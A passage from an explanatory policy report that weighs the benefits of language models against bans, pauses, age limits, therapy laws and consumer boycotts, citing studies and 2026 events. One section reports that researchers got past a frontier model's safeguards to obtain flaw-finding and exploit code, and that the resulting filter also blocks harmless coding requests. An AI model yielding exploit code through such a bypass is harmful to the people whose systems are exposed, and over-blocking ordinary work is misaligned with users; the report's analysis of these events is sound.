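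Some people would lose more than the average benefit suggests. Huddleston points out that some autistic people use ChatGPT to work out how to handle an argument with a friend or roommate. A blind person can use a phone to get a description of a room or a letter in seconds. Free services already connected blind people with sighted volunteers, but a user may not want to show a stranger a bank statement or a pregnancy test. There is little good data on how much these uses are worth, but it is easy to believe that they help, and the best alternative is often much worse.

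Huddleston also cites a survey of about 1,000 students who used Replika, a companion app, in which 30 said the app had stopped them from attempting suicide. The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of the 30 would have died without the app, or whether the app harmed others. A ban could exempt accessibility tools, but many disabled people use the same chatbots as everyone else. To keep access, they would have to prove a disability before logging in, or companies would have to build separate products for them.

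### Theorems, ciphers and software flaws

AI has changed mathematics more than any other field of research. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), an analysis from early December, found that in the previous six months mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems, ranked by how often papers mention them. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in a single year was four. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859.

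In October, OpenAI published results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that it fully solved 63% of them and solved special cases of another 27%. The paper estimates that each result took very roughly $100 to $1,000 worth of computing, not counting failed attempts. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (Willison, 2026) notes that OpenAI didn't say how many attempts had failed when it announced in the summer that it had solved ten problems for less than $2,000 each. For the October results, its model tried about 4,000 problems. If the failures cost as much as the successes, each result cost about 11 times as much, or between $1,000 and $11,000, which is still very cheap compared with months of a mathematician's time.

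The theorems' value to anyone else is much harder to judge. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results. One is a faster method for Fourier transforms, which computers use constantly to process sound and images, but the improvement is so tiny that he doesn't expect anyone to use it soon. He expects practical benefits eventually, once people understand the new ideas well enough to apply them. History supports him, since number theory had few uses before it became the basis of much of modern encryption. But that took a very long time, and a restriction that delays a theorem by two years may delay its uses by no more than two years.

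Cryptography has more immediate uses. In July, Anthropic spent about $100,000 using Claude Mythos Preview to find weaknesses in cryptographic methods. On 30 November it published four papers by an internal Claude model on lattice cryptography, which is meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (December 2026) explains that one paper describes a new attack, while the other three support the security of some lattice systems. A panel of cryptographers found that the attack doesn't break the American standards. Learning about a weakness in a method before the whole internet depends on it is very useful as long as the people who find the weakness publish it, which a spy agency with a similar model probably wouldn't do.

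AI has also sped up the search for flaws in ordinary software. OpenSSL, which encrypts a large share of the world's web traffic, disclosed six flaws in all of 2025 and 39 in the first seven months of 2026. AI found at least 18 of the 39, according to *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026). Microsoft was on course to disclose about 2.5 times as many flaws in 2026 as in 2025. The same review, from August, found no clear acceleration in seven measures of how efficient algorithms are, including the strength of a leading chess program. AI companies may be making such improvements privately, but the public record suggests that AI helps some areas of research much more than others.

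Finding more flaws doesn't necessarily make software safer. Many are minor, and fixing one helps only if somebody would otherwise have exploited it. In the first half of 2026, the number of newly recorded flaws was 45% higher than in the previous six months, and the number that attackers were known to have exploited was 10% higher. Attackers often exploit flaws months or years later, so it is too early to tell whether defenders are winning. A ban would be risky here because attackers would have the advantage if hospitals and software companies had to stop using AI to find flaws while criminals kept using downloaded models.

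### Curing most diseases in ten years

The heads of AI companies promise far larger benefits than the surveys and trials have measured. Anthropic's Dario Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If he is right, that benefit alone is worth far more than all the measured ones combined.

The forecast has some support, since AI has gone from being mocked for its arithmetic to proving famous conjectures in a few years. But a computer can't check a cure the way it can check a proof, because a cure has to work in people. Researchers have to find out what causes a disease, then design a treatment, test it and manufacture it. Drug candidates would have to wait for human trials, which usually take more than five years, and about nine in ten drugs that enter trials never reach approval. Unless trials become much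 faster, a cure that patients can get by 2031 would probably have to be in trials already.

Amodei has an answer to this in an earlier essay, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), where he argued that trials are slow partly because most drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect any effect. The number of patients needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. More effective drugs would therefore make trials cheaper and easier to fill, but some trials would still take years. For example, researchers testing whether a treatment prevents dementia in healthy 60-year-olds would have to follow them as they age.

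Amodei also sells AI, which is a reason for some caution about his forecast. However, he makes it at the start of an essay that argues for slowing down, and a more modest forecast would have suited that argument better. It is reasonable to give the forecast some weight, but less than a benefit that already exists. Someone who thinks it has a 10% chance of coming true should count about a tenth of its value in B.

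### Could existing or specialised AI do most of it?

Geoff Ralston, a former president of the startup accelerator Y Combinator, agrees that advanced AI will save lives but wants companies to stop building stronger general models. In *Stop!* (Ralston, 2026), he argues that they could build specialised systems instead, such as self-driving cars or AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. He adds that the benefits of today's models have only begun to spread, so society can gain a lot by using them more widely.

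Good evidence supports specialised systems in medicine. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, Hernström and colleagues (2025) tested a program that only reads breast scans. Screening with it found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do. No LLM trial in this section has as clear a result. Even a much simpler program can help. Before Penda used any LLM, it installed software that reminded clinicians of the guidelines for some common conditions. Within a year, and with other efforts to improve care, the share of care that followed the guidelines rose from 40% to over 90%.

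But specialised systems are narrow. Penda moved to an LLM because its earlier reminders covered only some conditions, and patients arrive with all sorts of problems. AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, which saves biologists a great deal of work, but it doesn't choose the target protein or run the trial.

The Kenyan studies are better evidence for Ralston's point about existing models. The tool ran on a model from 2024, and Korom and colleagues think the main obstacle in medical AI is now using models well, since models already do very well on tests. Clinicians who ignore good advice won't necessarily start listening because the next model is smarter. At the software company studied by He and colleagues, developers also gained more as they used AI more. The study found no clear extra gain for AI users after any of three major model releases, but that test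 was weak because only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last release.

Other evidence suggests that stopping development would lose many of the benefits. Demirer and colleagues found that each generation of coding tools added to the gains from the last, raising the number of commits by 40%, then 140%, then 180%. If development had stopped at the first generation, programmers would have missed most of the increase in commits, though less of the increase in finished software. Ralston's reply is even weaker in mathematics, because new general-purpose models solved the open problems, and a halt in 2025 would have prevented most of those results. Existing models won't be enough to cure diseases if that work turns out to be more like proving theorems than advising clinicians.

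### What each restriction gives up

The loss therefore depends very much on whether the restriction is, for example, a ban on all public use, a ban on chatbot therapy, or a one-year pause in training stronger models.

| Benefit | Ban on all use | Ban on therapy | One-year pause in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help for clinicians | Lost | Kept, if the law defines therapy narrowly | Kept |
| Faster coding | Lost | Kept | Kept, but the tools improve more slowly |
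| Value to American users | Most of $183 billion a year | The part that comes from therapy | Present value kept, some growth delayed |
| Repair of software flaws | Lost to those who obey | Kept | Kept |
| New theorems | Mostly lost, unless researchers are exempt | Kept | The hardest ones come later |
| Cures that need stronger models | Delayed if companies lose the money for research | Unaffected | Delayed by up to about a year |

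The surveys of users allow a rough comparison of a ban and a pause. Suppose companies had stopped training new models in July 2025 and the value of AI to each user had stayed at $98 a month. The number of users could still have grown to 115 million, because people can start using existing models. Total value in March 2026 would have been about $136 billion a year instead of $172 billion. The pause would have cost users about $37 billion a year, roughly a fifth of the cost of a ban. The true figure could be higher, since better models attract new users, or lower, since people get more out of a model as they learn to use it.

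Banning a single use sacrifices the least benefit, but lawmakers can easily ban the wrong one. A law against AI therapy might rule out Therabot, which did well in a staff-supervised trial, and leave people to discuss their depression with an ordinary chatbot that nobody supervises.

Nearly all of the benefits lost to a pause would be future ones, so the size of the loss depends on forecasts. About 62 million people die each year. Suppose there is a 10% chance that stronger AI will eventually prevent a third of those deaths, and that a one-year pause delays this by a full year. The expected loss is about 2 million lives. To save as many lives, the pause would have to lower the probability of human extinction by about 0.025 percentage points, or about 0.25 for someone certain that AI will prevent those deaths. Amodei, who expects cures sooner than almost anyone, thinks an extra year or two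 before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, provided developers spend the time on safety.

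## What happened where use was restricted?

Most figures for lost benefits are estimates of what people would lose if they couldn't use language models. In a few places, people have actually lost access, but the restrictions were mostly short or easy to get around. This makes them better evidence of what people do when they lose access than of whether a lasting restriction would make anyone safer.

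### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The authority's main complaint was that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train its models. It also objected that ChatGPT didn't check whether users were children. OpenAI restored access on 28 April, after adding privacy notices, a form for people to object to the use of their data and a step that asked Italians to confirm their age.

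The best-known study of the block is Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). They compared 1,786 GitHub users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France and reported that the Italians' output fell by about 50% in the first two business days.

That figure is for one measure of output, the chance that a user published a release (a version of a program that others can install) on a given day. It fell by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of about 2.4%, and only among users who listed a company or other organisation on their profile. The sample had about 960 such Italians, so the effect amounts to roughly 23 fewer releases. Given the margin of error, the fall could be anywhere from about a tenth to nine-tenths of the average. Broader measures of coding activity showed no significant change, and neither did releases over the next three working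 days.

So the study is weak evidence that the block did much damage to programmers' work. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a follow-up by the same economists with a larger sample, found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones did worse at routine tasks. Programmers could also still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that runs on OpenAI's technology.

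Many Italians looked for a way round the block. The usual method is a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. On the first working day of the block, Google searches about VPNs were 52 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than Kreitmeir and Raschky would have expected without it. Use of Tor bridges, hard-to-detect entry points to an anonymity network, rose by almost 10% over the week. The economists suggest that programmers lost two days finding a workaround and then carried on as before. This is plausible, but search figures don't show how many people got round the block.

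Evasion also makes a ban appear to hurt the people who obey it less than it does. *Beyond Code* (2025), another study of programmers during the block, explains that the measured effect is an average over people who lost ChatGPT and people who kept it through a VPN. If 40% of users evade a ban and lose no output, and average output falls by 6%, the people who complied lost 10%.

Investors reacted more strongly than programmers. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that shares of Italian firms more exposed to generative AI did about 9% worse during the block than shares of less exposed firms. According to a summary of the same title by Mirova, an investment firm, the researchers also used matched firms elsewhere in Europe.

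The block itself probably did not do that much damage. If a firm's shares trade at 15 times its yearly profit, a 9% fall equals about 16 months of profit, but the block lasted only four weeks. Investors may have feared that Italy would restrict AI for years, or other news may have affected the same firms. The result is therefore better evidence of how markets respond to a surprise than of what Italy's economy lost.

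The same team has more convincing evidence that the block reduced use. In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu and colleagues compared Italian financial analysts with foreign analysts covering the same companies. The Italians used AI less during the block and issued fewer earnings forecasts. Banks and brokers may enforce a legal order on their staff more strictly than programmers do on themselves.

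Jeremy Bertomeu complains in Savat (2023), *A cautionary tale*, that the regulator acted without consulting anyone affected or weighing benefits against drawbacks. That is a fair criticism of how it decided, but the regulator did get OpenAI to change its product within a month. This suggests that a short block is more useful for pressuring a company than for keeping people away from a chatbot.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

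On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released a frontier model in two versions. Claude Fable 5, which has much stronger safeguards, was for general use, and Claude Mythos 5 was for a few trusted organisations. Three days later, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched both versions off for all customers, including US citizens.

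Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then gave the same task to eight other models, some of them much weaker, and all eight could write the same demonstration.

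If so, this bypass barely helped attackers, and withdrawing Fable because of it barely lowered the risk. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. In the government's defense, officials who learn that someone has got past a safeguard can't tell within hours whether the same trick will unlock something worse, and a mistake with a model this good at hacking could do serious damage. That could justify suspending the model for a few days while experts check, but it is less clear that it justified 19 days.

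The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then the company had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, so some of the restriction's drawbacks continued after it ended.

### Where Fable's users went

Most developers who lost access to Fable 5 switched to Anthropic's next-best model. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days. Before the order that suspended Fable, 82.3% of their pull requests listed it as the model that had helped. During the suspension, 0.9% did, and 74.6% listed Claude Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on a standard coding test.

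Losing Fable hardly affected whether its users' code was accepted. Compared with 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable, access to Fable raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by 1.4 percentage points, with a range from a 1.4-point decrease to a 4.3-point increase. Fable users also opened about as many pull requests during the suspension as before it.

This doesn't show that the two models are equally useful. In a sample that Hua checked, the developers merged 95% of the pull requests themselves, mostly with nobody else's approval. About 93% were merged within a week even before Fable came out, which left little room for improvement. Better code might also save time months later, when somebody has to fix or extend it. But the study suggests that a short restriction on the best model does ordinary programmers little harm while the second-best is available.

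After Fable returned, only 26.9% of these developers' pull requests named it. Some developers may have decided that Opus was good enough. Fable had also become less convenient, because subscribers could use at most half of their weekly allowance on it, and after 7 July they had to pay extra.

Other people moved to Chinese models, though probably fewer than the headlines suggested. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post, tracked shares of traffic on the routing service OpenRouter. Anthropic's share fell from 20.7% in the week of the order to 17.6% two weeks later, while the share of GLM, a family of models from the Chinese company Z.ai, rose from zero to 6.7%. The zero seems to be a mistake, since the post's daily figures imply a share of 1% to 2%.

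Z.ai also released a new open-weight model, GLM-5.2, within days of the order, at about a tenth of Fable's price, and it would have gained users anyway. Gordon (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that Chinese models already held the top four places on OpenRouter before the withdrawal could have had much effect.

In the longer term, governments and large companies may also move away from American models. Lawyers quoted in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) said this was the first time anyone had enforced export controls against access to a running model. Earlier controls covered chips and model weights. A hospital in Seoul or a bank in Tokyo now knows that Washington can cut off its access to an American model overnight. The head of one Korean AI company called AI a "strategic national asset" that week and urged self-reliance. If countries like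 South Korea and Japan build their own frontier models or rely on Chinese ones, the United States will have less influence over how carefully developers behave. Nobody can yet tell how many countries will do this, because building a competitive model takes far longer than 19 days.

### A licence in all but name

On 2 June, ten days before the withdrawal, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It directed officials to write a framework under which developers would give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. A group led by the National Security Agency was to develop the framework (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). Participation is voluntary, and the order says that it creates no licensing requirement.

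In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government now decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. After what happened to Anthropic, any developer that turns down a government request knows what may follow. On 26 June OpenAI gave its new GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told officials who they were. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

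People with quite different politics agree. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in Trump's White House, predicted this when Trump signed the order, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) includes his view that events had proved him right. Officials have sometimes talked the same way. When the controls on Fable ended, the commerce secretary said they had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

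The government reportedly finished the framework in early August but has not published it. In *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare article from October, Conner (2026) points out that outsiders don't know which models it covers, who may see it or whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, is suing for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

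Secrecy makes the break-even test almost impossible to apply, because outsiders can't estimate how much the system lowers the risk without knowing what officials test for or what would make them refuse. Secrecy also makes abuse easier to hide. Conner imagines an administration that lets one political party use a powerful new model before an election and denies it to the other. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but a published rule and a right of appeal would make it much harder to do.

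One can accept all of this and still support some government power over releases. Conner wants Congress to let the president restrict a dangerous model temporarily, subject to disclosure and review by the courts. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a clear process set out in law. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June order arbitrary because it followed no formal test and came only after people had started to use the model.

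Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework also takes a hands-off approach to open models, including the most advanced Chinese ones. This leaves a large gap, because an attacker who can't get past a closed American model's safeguards can download an open model instead, though open models are weaker.

### Giving defenders a head start

Project Glasswing restricted Mythos Preview before the public depended on it. The first organisations to get access included Apple, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, which supports software that much of the internet runs on. Institutions in about 15 countries eventually took part, according to Gordon.

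| | Project Glasswing | June withdrawal | GPT-5.6 preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Anthropic | The Commerce Department | OpenAI, at the government's request |
| When | Before any public release | Three days after release | Before public release |
| Who had access | Organisations that Anthropic selected | No customers at first, then some American organisations | A small group of partners |
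| How long until wider access | About two months, to a safeguarded model of the same class | 19 days | About two weeks |

Glasswing is the best designed of the three for reducing harm from hacking, because it kept the model from most attackers while defenders used it. The June order temporarily hindered defenders, because Anthropic also had to switch off Mythos 5 for the Glasswing partners who were using it to find flaws. The government let some American organisations have it back on 26 June, but foreign partners had to wait longer.

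But a head start is useful only if defenders can finish their repairs before it runs out. Suppose a company finds 1,000 serious flaws and can fix 100 a month. If rival models catch up after seven months, 300 flaws will still be open when attackers get the same ability. A small hospital may get no head start, because it wasn't on the list and has nobody to install the repairs. Anthropic, a private company, also decided which banks and governments would be safer than others, however sensible its choices were.

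### Schools that changed their minds

New York City's public schools blocked ChatGPT on their devices and networks in January 2023 and lifted the block in May. Chancellor David Banks wrote that "knee-jerk fear" had led the schools to overlook how the technology could help pupils and teachers. Most Australian states also blocked ChatGPT in public schools that year. In October 2023, Australia's education ministers agreed to allow AI in schools from 2024 under a national framework.

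These reversals show only that officials changed their minds. The blocks ended before anyone could have measured their effect on learning, so the reversals don't prove that school bans fail, though they are sometimes treated as proof. The Turkish trial described earlier suggests that officials had been right to worry about pupils copying answers. The main weakness of the New York block was that it applied only to school equipment, so it kept ChatGPT only from pupils who had no phone or computer of their own.

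New South Wales built a chatbot for its public schools that asks pupils guiding questions instead of giving them the answer, much as the tutoring version did in Turkey. The state's teachers now have a safer chatbot to recommend.

### Companions and minors

Character.AI lets users talk to invented characters. In November 2025, after several families had sued over harm to their children, it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with the characters and began checking users' ages. A company can impose a restriction like this quickly, but it can also lift it, and its rivals don't have to follow.

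Since January 2026, California has required companies that offer companion chatbots to keep a procedure for dealing with suicidal users. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept minors from any companion chatbot foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm, because he feared it could lead to a total ban on minors' use. His fear was reasonable, since no company can guarantee that a chatbot will never behave harmfully.

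US Senator Ted Cruz's CHATBOT Act would require parental controls and let children under 13 use chatbots only through a family account. It is milder than Senator Hawley's original bill, which would have banned AI companions for minors. Hashim notes in *Government control of AI has begun* that Cruz's bill has support from influential Democrats but also contains "massive carve outs" that protect companies from liability.

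The case for a firm age limit is that it doesn't depend on parents. Many parents don't know what their children discuss with a chatbot, and the children most at risk may be those whose parents are least attentive. A limit also means that no family has to be the only one that says no.

The main objection to age limits is that a company can't identify children without checking adults as well. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, has made this argument for years against Canadian bills that would make websites verify ages. Canadian politicians have since debated limits on children's use of chatbots too. Character.AI said that fewer than one in ten of its users were under 18, so more than nine adults would have to prove their age for each minor. These checks create a new store of sensitive data. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained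 photographs of identity documents that about 70,000 users had sent in to settle disputes about their age.

Age checks are also easy to evade. When Britain began requiring them for pornography in July 2025, Proton, which sells a VPN, reported that British sign-ups rose by more than 1,400% within hours. Many of the new users were probably adults who didn't want to show ID. If a company checked ages in every country, a teenager couldn't get around the check with a VPN but could still use a borrowed account.

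The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that gets some of its money from technology companies, has opposed broad age bans on social media, partly because young people would lose the benefits. This objection applies more strongly to chatbots, since far more teenagers use them for schoolwork than for companionship. ITIF prefers a setting that parents switch on once in a child's phone and that apps would have to follow. This exposes much less personal data than age checks do, but it doesn't protect children whose parents never switch it on. A sensible compromise would be to require all chatbots to follow the setting and to demand stronger proof of age only for products sold as companions.

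### The Illinois therapy law

Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025. Only licensed professionals may provide therapy there, and they may not leave treatment decisions or therapeutic conversations to an AI. They may still use AI for paperwork and, with a patient's consent, for other support. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

The strongest reason for the law is accountability. Therapists train for years, have to act when a patient is in danger and can lose their licence for serious mistakes, but apps aren't licensed. The law also stops companies from charging for "therapy" that no clinician has checked.

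Illinois's ban on AI therapy doesn't cover ChatGPT, because ChatGPT doesn't call itself a therapist. The company behind Ash, an app built for mental health, blocked it in the state and told users that the law had banned apps like Ash while leaving unregulated chatbots free to cause harm. The company had a commercial interest in this complaint, but the problem is real, since the law restricts most heavily the products that openly state their purpose, which are also the easiest for a regulator to inspect. Illinois could fix this by licensing AI therapy tools that have done well in trials and have clinicians supervising them.

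### When displacement makes things worse

Let s be the share of users who move to a substitute after a restriction, and r how harmful the substitute is compared with the original. The restriction reduces the harm to these users only if

s × r < 1

An Italian who reached ChatGPT through a VPN was using the same product, so the substitute was just as harmful (r = 1), and the block could reduce harm only among people who stopped using ChatGPT. Most of Fable's users moved to a weaker model, so for hacking r was probably below 1. For therapy, r may be above 1. If 60% of the people who lose a supervised app switch to an ordinary chatbot that is twice as harmful, s × r is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and the law increases harm by 20%. Nobody has measured s or r for the limits on therapy or on minors. Legislators could learn a lot by paying for surveys before and after a law takes effect.

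Displacement also depends on where the restriction applies. Italy's block applied only within the country, so users could get round it with a cheap VPN. A VPN was useless in June 2026, because Anthropic had switched the model off everywhere. A rule for a few frontier developers is therefore much easier to enforce than one for millions of users, as long as nobody can download an equally capable model.

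For most social harms, rules about how a chatbot behaves also give people less reason to evade them than rules about who may use it. A teenager who can still get help with calculus has little reason to borrow an adult's account, even if the chatbot refuses to play a girlfriend. A broad ban gives everyone it covers a reason to get around it, including the many people who were using the product harmlessly. Rules about behaviour can also fail, when a company writes a weak filter or a user finds a way past it. But the company can then correct the filter, as Anthropic did with Fable, whereas a government can do little about users who have moved to a service it doesn't control.

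## Does refusing to use language models slow dangerous development?

People who want less AI don't have to wait for a government, because they can stop using it themselves. Whether that slows development depends on Emily Bender's argument that every use builds the case for the next model. Spelled out, the reasoning is roughly this:

1. Users bring a company revenue and data, and they make it seem normal to rely on LLMs.
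2. Revenue and popularity persuade investors that demand will keep growing.
3. The company spends the investors' money and its own revenue on chips, data centres and researchers.
4. With more of these, it builds stronger models sooner.

If this is right, anyone worried about catastrophic risk has some reason to give up even harmless uses, such as asking for recipes. The reasoning is weakest for people who don't pay. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI began showing adverts in ChatGPT in February 2026 and by August expected about $1 billion a year from them. With roughly a billion users, that is about a dollar per user each year. If answering a free user's questions costs OpenAI more than that, the company saves money when the user leaves. But it also loses conversations that it might have used for training, and its user numbers look slightly worse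 to investors.

### The comparison with veganism

*Why not just boycott LLMs?*, a 2023 post on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good), compares refusing LLMs to refusing meat. One vegan has almost no effect on the meat market, but the number of vegans in Germany doubled between 2016 and 2020, and the market for plant-based products almost doubled in the last two of those years. The post suggests that people who can't give up LLMs should use them less, as some people do with meat, or adopt them later.

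The author hoped that a small group could have a large effect because technically knowledgeable people were a big part of the early market. A visible protest could also bring bad publicity. In 2022, artists posted images protesting AI art on the portfolio site ArtStation, and the site drew more criticism by taking them down. The author also thought it was a good time to start because PhD applicants were not yet competing only with people who used LLMs.

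That last argument is much weaker now. Bender made a similar one in *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, where she compared AI to plastic, which is expensive and time-consuming to avoid because it is everywhere. She thought refusal was especially powerful because AI was not yet so deeply embedded. But half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, now pay Anthropic $100,000 a year, according to *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026). Many of their employees would find it hard to refuse to use AI.

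Several people who replied to the forum post thought that abstainers would lose influence. One compared them to people who quit social media for good reasons but weakened their movement because they no longer argued for it there. Another pointed out that being vegan rarely means giving up a career, and argued that if cooking meat were one of the best-paid and most respected jobs, a vegan might do more good by staying good at it and spending the income on changing the system. This commenter also doubted that many people would stick to a boycott of tools that are useful at work and easy to use in secret.

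The objection is strong for people whose work reduces the danger. Suppose 2,000 people work on AI safety and an LLM makes one of them 5% more productive. She raises the field's output by one part in 40,000, while her $240 subscription raises Anthropic's revenue by less than one part in 200 million. But this doesn't justify her using it for other things, such as making holiday pictures. The forum post warns about motivated reasoning, since people who enjoy a new tool can easily convince themselves that they need it for something important. Many users would also lose little by stopping, since about half of American users said they would give up AI for a month for around $11.

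### What one cancellation does

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion a year at that rate. Canceling a $20-a-month subscription would cost the company $240 a year, about 3.5 billionths of its revenue. A million cancellations would cost it about 0.35%. Revenue grew by 47% during the quarter, and at that pace the company would make up the loss in about 20 hours.

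Cancelling a subscription has a tiny expected effect on how much computing power Anthropic buys. Anthropic won't change its plans over $240 in lost revenue, but it buys computing power in large amounts. Suppose it cancels one $100 million order for every $100 million of revenue it loses. It would then take about 417,000 cancellations to stop an order, so each cancellation has about a 1 in 417,000 chance of being the one that stops it. The expected reduction in orders is 1/417,000 of $100 million, or $240. The same reasoning applies to a vegan who stops buying chicken from a supermarket that orders it by the crate.

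Whether $240 matters depends on what is at stake. Suppose, very generously, that the whole industry's progress depended on Anthropic's revenue, so that a million cancellations would delay stronger models by 20 hours and one cancellation would delay them by 0.07 seconds. Suppose also that a year's delay would lower the probability of extinction by one percentage point, preventing 80 million expected deaths. One cancellation would then prevent about 0.18 expected deaths, which is worth about $270,000 at the earlier example's value of $1.5 million per life.

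But most of this effect would disappear, because rivals would carry on and Anthropic could borrow or spend its savings. If 1% of the effect remained, the cancellation would be worth $2,700, more than the average American user would want for giving up AI for a year. If 0.01% remained, it would be worth $27, and most users would lose more than that by quitting. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. So "one person makes no difference" is a poor argument against a boycott, and it would be better to ask how much each lost dollar slows progress.

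Consumers also provide only a small part of the revenue. In the year to September, about 11,900 large customers brought in 74% of Anthropic's revenue and some 40 million smaller ones brought in the rest, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. The five largest customers accounted for about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so losing them would reduce revenue about as much as losing all 40 million small customers. An employee who persuades a firm to drop a $10 million contract removes as much revenue as 42,000 people cancelling a subscription.

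### What investors expect

Investors pay for the revenue they expect in the future, so a boycott might have its largest effect by making them less optimistic. Fried discusses what it would take for Anthropic to reach a valuation of $2 trillion, about 29 times its current yearly revenue. If a boycott convinced investors that a company of that size was worth 1% less, its value would fall by $20 billion, more than 80 times what a million subscribers pay in a year. But for that to happen, investors would have to see the cancellations as a sign that many more people would leave, and they are unlikely to notice a 0.35% drop in revenue at a company growing by 47% a quarter.

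OpenAI recently gave its investors a much bigger shock when it reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion in October, $20 billion less than it had told them a month before, according to Landymore. A boycott would need 83 million people to cancel subscriptions of $240 a year to reduce revenue by that much. The news added to speculation about an AI bubble, yet a month later OpenAI was still preparing to list its shares. Investors may have reacted more calmly than they would to a mass departure of customers, because the shortfall came from a mistaken expectation. Still, their reaction suggests that a boycott would have to be enormous to frighten them.

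### QuitGPT

The best-known boycott so far, QuitGPT, targets one company. It began in January 2026 and asks people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, delete the app and move to other chatbots. Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral* lists its early complaints, including a reported donation by OpenAI's president to a pro-Trump political fund and the use of AI in government enforcement. The campaign grew rapidly at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to put its models on classified military networks. Hours earlier, the government had blacklisted Anthropic for refusing the same deal.

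IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* cites figures from the analytics firm Sensor Tower that the number of Americans uninstalling the ChatGPT app jumped by 295% on 28 February. New installations fell by 13% that day. These percentages don't show how many people left. If 20,000 Americans delete the app on an ordinary day, then 79,000 did so on 28 February, a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users.

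The campaign's own count is even less informative. It claimed 1.5 million supporters at the start of March (Farrant 2026, *'Cancel ChatGPT'*) and 2.5 million soon afterwards. The 2.5 million included people who had only shared news of the boycott on social media, according to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*. By June the count was four million, which QuitGPT said it had based on website signatures, social media shares and app data (Tom's Guide, *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*). The same person could easily be counted more than once. Even if all four million had quit, they would have been less than 0.5% of ChatGPT's users.

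Alberto's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* estimates the effect of ten million people leaving ChatGPT, probably far more than actually left. If 5% of them had been paying $20 a month, OpenAI would lose $10 million a month. Over a year, that would be 0.4% of the roughly $30 billion it hoped to earn in 2026.

ChatGPT had been losing ground to its rivals for a year before the boycott had much support. Alberto reports that its share of the American mobile chatbot market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% in January 2026. Grok and Google's Gemini gained most of what it lost. Boycott supporters sometimes cite the fall as evidence of OpenAI's weakness, which is fair, but it can't be evidence that the boycott worked.

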